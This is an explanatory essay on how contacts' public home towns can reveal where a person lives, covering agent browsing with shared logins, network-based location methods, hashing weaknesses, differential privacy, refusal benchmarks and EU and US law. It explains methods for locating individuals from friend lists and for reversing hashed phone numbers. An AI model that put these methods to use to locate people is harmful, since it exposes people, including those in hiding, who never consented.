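An agent that browses the web can also look for information about people its user has never met. Without logging in, it can read only what any outsider can, such as public friend and follower lists. Muse can also use logins its user has shared. If Marta shares her social network login, the agent may see what she can, including home towns her friends show only to friends.

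Platforms limit how quickly one visitor can read these lists, which protects a whole population better than it protects one person. Jurgens and colleagues estimated that collecting follower lists for 15 million Twitter users would take about 29 years, or roughly one minute per user. That is too slow for mapping the platform but fast enough for someone interested in a single person.

Whether an agent would agree to look through a stranger's contacts depends on its training and its operator's rules, which may differ between products.

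The estimate could still be poor. An agent that stops after a few dozen profiles would have about as much evidence as Casanova and Alvarez had for each Truth Social user, and they put little trust in inference from friends.

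## Protections and how far they have been tested

A protection can remove Marta's ties, her contacts' locations, the ability to combine the two, or an assistant's answer.

| What the protection removes | Examples | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Hidden friend lists, selective contact permissions, decoy ties | The user, and often her contacts | Friends are harder to find, and apps can do less with contacts |
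| Contacts' locations | Hidden or vaguer home towns | Each contact | Old friends and local groups are harder to find |
| The ability to combine data | On-device processing, separation between users, short retention | The company | Smaller models, fewer friend suggestions, less memory |
| The answer | Refusals, random noise in results | The company | Some harmless questions go unanswered, and statistics become less accurate |

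### Removing ties

If Marta hides her friend list but 60% of her contacts leave theirs public, an outsider who finds those lists can recover about six of her ten located contacts. That is still above the cut-off of five that Backstrom and colleagues recommended. A platform could instead hide a tie whenever either person hides their list. Marta's setting would then hide her ties without her friends having to change their own settings, though the platform would still have access to every tie. People would also find it harder to check whether a friend request comes from someone their friends know.

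Since 2024, iPhone users have been able to share only chosen contacts with an app. If Marta shares 20 of her 300 contacts, the app learns nothing from her about the other 280. This protects Marta herself less than it protects them, because 20 relatives and close friends may be enough to locate her. In the Twitter simulation by Garcia and colleagues, discarding most of a person's contacts at random barely changed the location error. A permission that withheld particular fields could help more, since an assistant needs Tomas's number to message him but not his street address.

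A user can also add misleading ties. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Your Actions Tell Where You Are*, simulated this as a defence against their own method for finding Twitter users in a metropolitan area. The method starts with people whose profiles name a city in the area, about 16% of the estimated number of Twitter users there. It then looks for accounts that follow people in this group and have followers in it. It ranks these accounts by how local their ties are, for example by what share of the accounts they follow are in the group. It adds the top-ranked account to the group, updates the scores and repeats the process.

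Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Tucson, Philadelphia, Chicago and Los Angeles. They hid the locations of about 84% of the people who had listed one, and mixed them with users from elsewhere. They report finding 86.6% of local users with 73.2% accuracy, but the two figures come from lists of different lengths. The 73.2% is the accuracy of a list with as many accounts as there were local users, so that list also included 73.2% of the local users. The 86.6% comes from a list of every candidate, and longer lists were less accurate. Both figures also appear to count the people the method started with. Excluding them, about 68% of the accounts on the shorter list were local.

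To test the defence, Zhang and colleagues gave each hidden user extra ties to people outside the area. Accuracy fell as they added more ties, because the method ranks accounts by the share of their ties that are local. If someone follows 50 accounts and ten are in the local group, the share is 20%. Following another 50 accounts, all belonging to distant strangers, lowers it to 10%.

The same trick works less well against an observer who counts contacts by town. If Marta adds 20 contacts in 20 different cities, Elmstead's share of her located contacts falls from eight in ten to eight in thirty, but no other town has close to eight. She would need at least nine contacts in a single decoy town to mislead a simple count. Scattered decoys could still help against a method that skips people with widely spread contacts, such as Compton and colleagues' method.

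The defence was also easier to carry out in the simulation than it would be in practice. Some of the added ties ran from strangers to the user, but real users can't make strangers follow them. An observer who counts only mutual follows could discard most of the decoys. Because every hidden user received decoys at once, the result doesn't show how well the defence would work for one person acting alone. Following strangers would also fill that person's feed with their posts.

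The study also shows a weakness in platforms' limits on data collection. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one account would need about 485 years to collect the followers of all 255 million Twitter users. Their method avoids most of that work by checking only accounts connected to people already known to live in the area.

### Removing contacts' locations

Marta's contacts can hide their home towns, but seven of the eight in Elmstead would have to do so before the town clearly lost its lead. Hiding only some towns may achieve little, since the Facebook method still placed most people within 25 miles of home after Backstrom and colleagues removed 75% of the known addresses. But they removed addresses at random, and friends who agreed to hide their towns could protect one person much better.

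Marta's contacts could also list their county instead of their town. Old friends could still recognise them, and simply counting the listed places would identify only Marta's county. A language model might still recover some of the towns from other clues.

The developer of an assistant could remove addresses and towns from contact cards before the model reads them. Removing them from messages is much harder. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 US adults to rewrite short synthetic comments so that a language model could not infer a particular fact about the writer, such as location or occupation. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool that detects and removes personal details, succeeded at most 24% of the time, even when counting only the comments in which it detected something.

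One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the reference to the building with "a famous palace", but the model still inferred Munich. A participant prevented the inference by also removing the monarch and the ornate halls. Someone removing such clues from a mailbox would have to find them in thousands of messages about hundreds of people.

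### Removing the ability to combine data

Hashing phone numbers, as OpenAI does for its contact import, doesn't hide ties from the company. The company can hash Tomas's number, look up the resulting code and find every user who uploaded the number.

The police could ask the company to do the same. The Dutch privacy regulator raised this possibility in a case about WhatsApp, according to the European Data Protection Board (2021), which settles disputes between Europe's national regulators. Giving each user's upload a different secret code would hide the shared contact, but it would also prevent matching, which is the purpose of the codes.

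Hashing may not even hide the phone number, because there are so few possible numbers that a computer can hash them all and see which one matches. The Dutch regulator estimated that this would take about three minutes for the country's 54 million mobile numbers, using hardware from 2017. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2020) compared three efficient ways of reversing hashed mobile numbers and called the hashing protocols then in use "severely broken". Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies in 2024 not to claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous.

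Outsiders can do some matching without access to the database by submitting large numbers of guesses to a service's contact search. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), a study of account discovery, describes a 2012 test that found 21,095 WhatsApp accounts among 10 million US numbers in two and a half hours. It also reports that such searches still work. They reveal which numbers have accounts, but not who knows whom.

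A stronger protection is to store no ties at all. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2022) cite a survey in which 5 of 12 messaging apps, including WhatsApp and Telegram, uploaded the user's whole address book. In the WhatsApp case, the Hungarian regulator suggested that the company regularly check users' contact lists for people who had recently joined, instead of storing a permanent list of non-users. The app would have to read the address book repeatedly, but the company would no longer keep a lasting record of who knows Tomas.

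*On-device processing* goes further, because the assistant reads contacts and messages on the phone and doesn't send them to the company. The company then can't combine Marta's ties with other users' data, but Marta, or someone holding her unlocked phone, can still ask where Tomas lives. The models that fit on a phone are also less capable, and a cloud backup or a request to a larger model could still send the same data to the company.

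Separating users from one another, as Muse does with virtual machines, can bring a similar benefit while the data stays in the cloud. It does little for Marta, because her own agent already sees all her ties.

An auditor could test whether data from different accounts is kept separate by adding the same invented person to several test accounts, with a different detail in each. If the assistant in one account mentioned a detail stored only in another, the separation would have failed. Even if the assistant passed the test, data could still be combined across accounts without the assistant ever revealing it.

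Keeping data only briefly limits what an intruder or a court can obtain later, but the assistant loses useful history. It can also make an estimate of someone's current location more accurate. If Marta has moved, an estimate based on her old schoolmates would give the wrong town. A company that keeps only the last three months of messages would mostly have the people she talks to now. Deleting messages achieves little if the company keeps the estimate it made from them, since a home location can stay correct for years.

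### Adding noise to the answer

Publishers of data often try to hide individuals in groups. Under *k-anonymity*, each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others in the data. Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, explain that this fails if everyone in the group shares the sensitive fact. If an observer knows that Marta is one of 16 people who all live in Elmstead, the observer knows where she lives without knowing which of the 16 she is.

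*Differential privacy* limits how much a result can reveal about any one record, usually by adding random noise. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one record. A procedure K satisfies the definition if, for every possible result R,

Pr[K(D₁) = R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) = R]

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. Including a record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε = 0.1, but up to about 22,000 times as likely when ε = 10.

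In a social graph, a record can be a single tie or a person with all their ties, and protecting single ties doesn't necessarily hide a home. Suppose Marta has eight located contacts in Elmstead and two in another city. A procedure adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to both counts, then names the place with the higher total. With ε = 1, it names Elmstead 99.5% of the time. The result reveals little about whether Marta knows any particular person in Elmstead, but it almost always reveals the town, because all eight ties support the same answer. With ε = 0.1, it names the other city 36% of the time, which offers real protection but makes the answer nearly useless.

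Protecting a whole person is stricter, because the result must be almost as likely whether or not Marta and all her ties are in the data. It therefore can't reliably reveal where she lives. This suits statistics about many people, such as the average distance between friends, but an observer could still apply those statistics to ties that are visible elsewhere. For example, even if Facebook had published its friendship curve with differential privacy, anyone with Marta's friend list could have used the curve to locate her.

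Beigi and Liu also note that dependence between records weakens the guarantee, and friends' home towns are clearly dependent. Adding noise to published results also does not limit a company that holds the original graph.

### Refusing to answer

Developers can train an assistant to refuse. A sample safety policy in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) requires refusal when a user asks for a person's address. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written rules of behaviour, quotes examples in which it is a mistake to refuse to give a mayor's phone number and email, and also a mistake to help compile the home addresses of a company's employees.

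Tests of voice assistants cover related cases. In one test, *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) asked an assistant who lived at a certain address. The assistant said it didn't know, but suggested a property website or an estate agent. A judge model marked the reply as unsafe because it could help someone find the residents. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a privacy benchmark for speech models, treats a person's private location, among other information, as off limits.

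These examples concern addresses, residents or whereabouts, not towns inferred from friends. An assistant that refuses to look up Tomas's address might still say that he probably lives near Elmstead because his running club meets there. A direct test could use invented contact data that doesn't state where Tomas lives. It would measure how often the assistant infers his town, both when asked openly and during ordinary tasks such as planning a visit. It should also measure unnecessary refusals, since people have good reasons to ask which friends live near a city they are about to visit.

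Even if an assistant always refused, the contacts, messages and stored notes would still exist. A different model connected to the same account might answer, and an employee or intruder with access to the data could read it without using a model. A refusal can protect Tomas from Marta's curiosity, but it doesn't protect him from the company that runs the assistant.

### What users foresee and accept

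People can protect themselves only against inferences they expect. Wang and colleagues showed each participant four comments and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. On average, participants recognised the attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. Only 8% recognised all four, and 14% recognised none. Location was the easiest to recognise, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%.

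This may overstate how alert people are in everyday use, because participants knew they were looking for privacy risks. A comment about a local landmark also has an obvious connection to location, while a contact list contains no such comment. The study therefore doesn't show whether people realise that their friends' towns can reveal their own.

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of them. Participants were mostly curious and comfortable, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system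 to have.

Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference and what it was about.

| Who would use it | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools that act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The low ratings for relationships suggest that people may also be wary of inferences drawn from their contacts. But the sample was small, young and familiar with AI, and Monteiro and colleagues asked people only about inferences concerning themselves. One participant said that help with emails was worth the loss of privacy, and that choosing to use the service amounted to consent. Tomas made no such choice when Marta connected her mailbox, and he gets no help with his emails.

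### Why a user's consent doesn't cover contacts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must come from the person the data is about, so Marta can consent to an assistant's use of her own data but not Tomas's. The company needs another legal basis for handling his details, most likely its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against his interests and rights. It must generally tell him that it has his data, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

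Asking every contact for consent would not solve the problem either. Marta's eight friends in Elmstead could all agree to share their towns without realising that this exposes hers. Even if Tomas opts out, the company has to keep some record of his number so that it can reject the number each time someone uploads it.

### Settled points in EU law

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An estimate that Marta lives in Elmstead meets this definition once someone links it to her, even if the estimate is wrong. The regulation's definition of profiling explicitly includes using personal data to predict a person's location. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data can include opinions and assessments about someone. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals a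 person's sexual orientation only indirectly, through their partner's name.

Marta can therefore ask a company for its estimate of her home and, in many cases, object to its use. She also has the right to correct it, but correcting a wrong town would mean disclosing the right one, so asking for deletion makes more sense for someone in hiding.

The *household exemption* excludes purely personal or household activities from the GDPR. The regulation's introductory text lists correspondence and keeping addresses as examples, so Marta doesn't need Tomas's permission to have him in her address book. Under the same text, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities. The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly, ruling that it doesn't cover publishing details about other people on a website open to anyone (*Lindqvist*, 2003) or running a home security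 camera that films a public street (*Ryneš*, 2014).

Regulators can also act against companies that mishandle location data. According to Europrivacy, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, including how long it kept data from two features. The case concerned location data from people's use of Google's services, not locations inferred from their friends.

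### The WhatsApp decision and its appeal

The leading European case on non-users in address books began in December 2018, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into what WhatsApp told people about its use of their data. WhatsApp's optional contact feature read the numbers in users' address books, including those of people without accounts. The Journal (2021) reports that WhatsApp argued it was only a *processor*, acting on its users' instructions, not a *controller*, which decides how and why to use data. The commission rejected this argument, according to *Irish Data Protection Commission WhatsApp decision*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

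The harder question was whether a non-user's number remained personal data after WhatsApp had hashed it. WhatsApp used "lossy" hashing, in which several numbers share a code, and said each code stood for at least 16 numbers. It stored each code with the phone numbers of the users who had uploaded a matching contact, so it could notify them when that contact joined.

The Irish commission initially accepted that the codes were anonymous, so it lowered the proposed fine for failing to inform non-users from €75–100 million to €30–50 million. Several other regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the commission on this point in July 2021.

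The Board found that each code could stand for at most 16 phone numbers, not at least 16. Many possible numbers belong to nobody, and WhatsApp could rule out others because they belonged to its own users, so a code might stand for a single person. The links to users made identification easier still, because in a large network the pattern of people connected to a code becomes "fairly unique". The Board concluded that the table of codes and linked users was personal data, and that it was irrelevant that WhatsApp had no motive to identify non-users.

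This reasoning is directly relevant to assistants that store hashed contacts, because it treats the ties themselves as a means of identifying someone. The case was about transparency, and the decision didn't address home locations, so it doesn't establish that using those ties to infer where someone lives is illegal.

The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2022), a summary of its final decision of August 2021, lists a fine of €225 million, a reprimand and an order to change the company's practices. The fine covered failures towards users as well as non-users.

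WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision, but the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in 2022 without considering its merits. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union set that dismissal aside in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* and sent the case back to the General Court to decide, among other things, whether WhatsApp had broken the GDPR. The Court of Justice neither confirmed nor rejected the Board's view of hashed numbers.

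### Open questions in EU law

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people behind it. The ruling would help WhatsApp little if WhatsApp can identify those people itself, as the Board found, but it could matter for an outside company that receives only the codes.

The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. According to the National Law Review, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor object that the proposal goes further than this judgment allows.

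It is also unclear how the law treats an inference that nobody has made yet. A company may hold all the data it needs to estimate where Marta lives without ever doing so. The eight profiles in Elmstead are personal data about her friends, and her ties are personal data about her, but she has no estimate to see, correct or delete. She could object to the use of her ties, but she might have no reason to think of it.

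AI agents also make the household exemption harder to apply. If Marta asks an agent to remember her friends' birthdays, her part is probably exempt. If the agent keeps a page on everyone in her messages without her asking, the company looks more like a controller, because it designed the agent to do so. The WhatsApp decision supports that view, but it concerned a fixed feature, not an agent that selects what to record. Marta could also lose her own exemption if she used the agent for her business or had it publish what it found about a stranger.

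### US rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024, in a case involving precise locations from people's phones, it barred the data broker X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling or sharing sensitive location data. A company that promised not to work out where people live and then did so from their contacts could face a deception claim, but the promise would be an important part of the case.

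California's privacy law gives extra protection to "precise geolocation", which it defines as data that is derived from a device and can locate someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). A town estimated from a friend list neither comes from a device nor is that precise. It may still be ordinary personal information, because the law also covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can generally ask to see such inferences, even if the business generated them itself. It is less certain that a home town alone counts as part of a profile.

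The main precedent on government access is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past phone locations from a phone company. The Court stressed how detailed and comprehensive those records are. An estimate of someone's home town based on their friends is neither detailed nor comprehensive, and the Court didn't decide whether police would need a warrant for the contact list used to make it.
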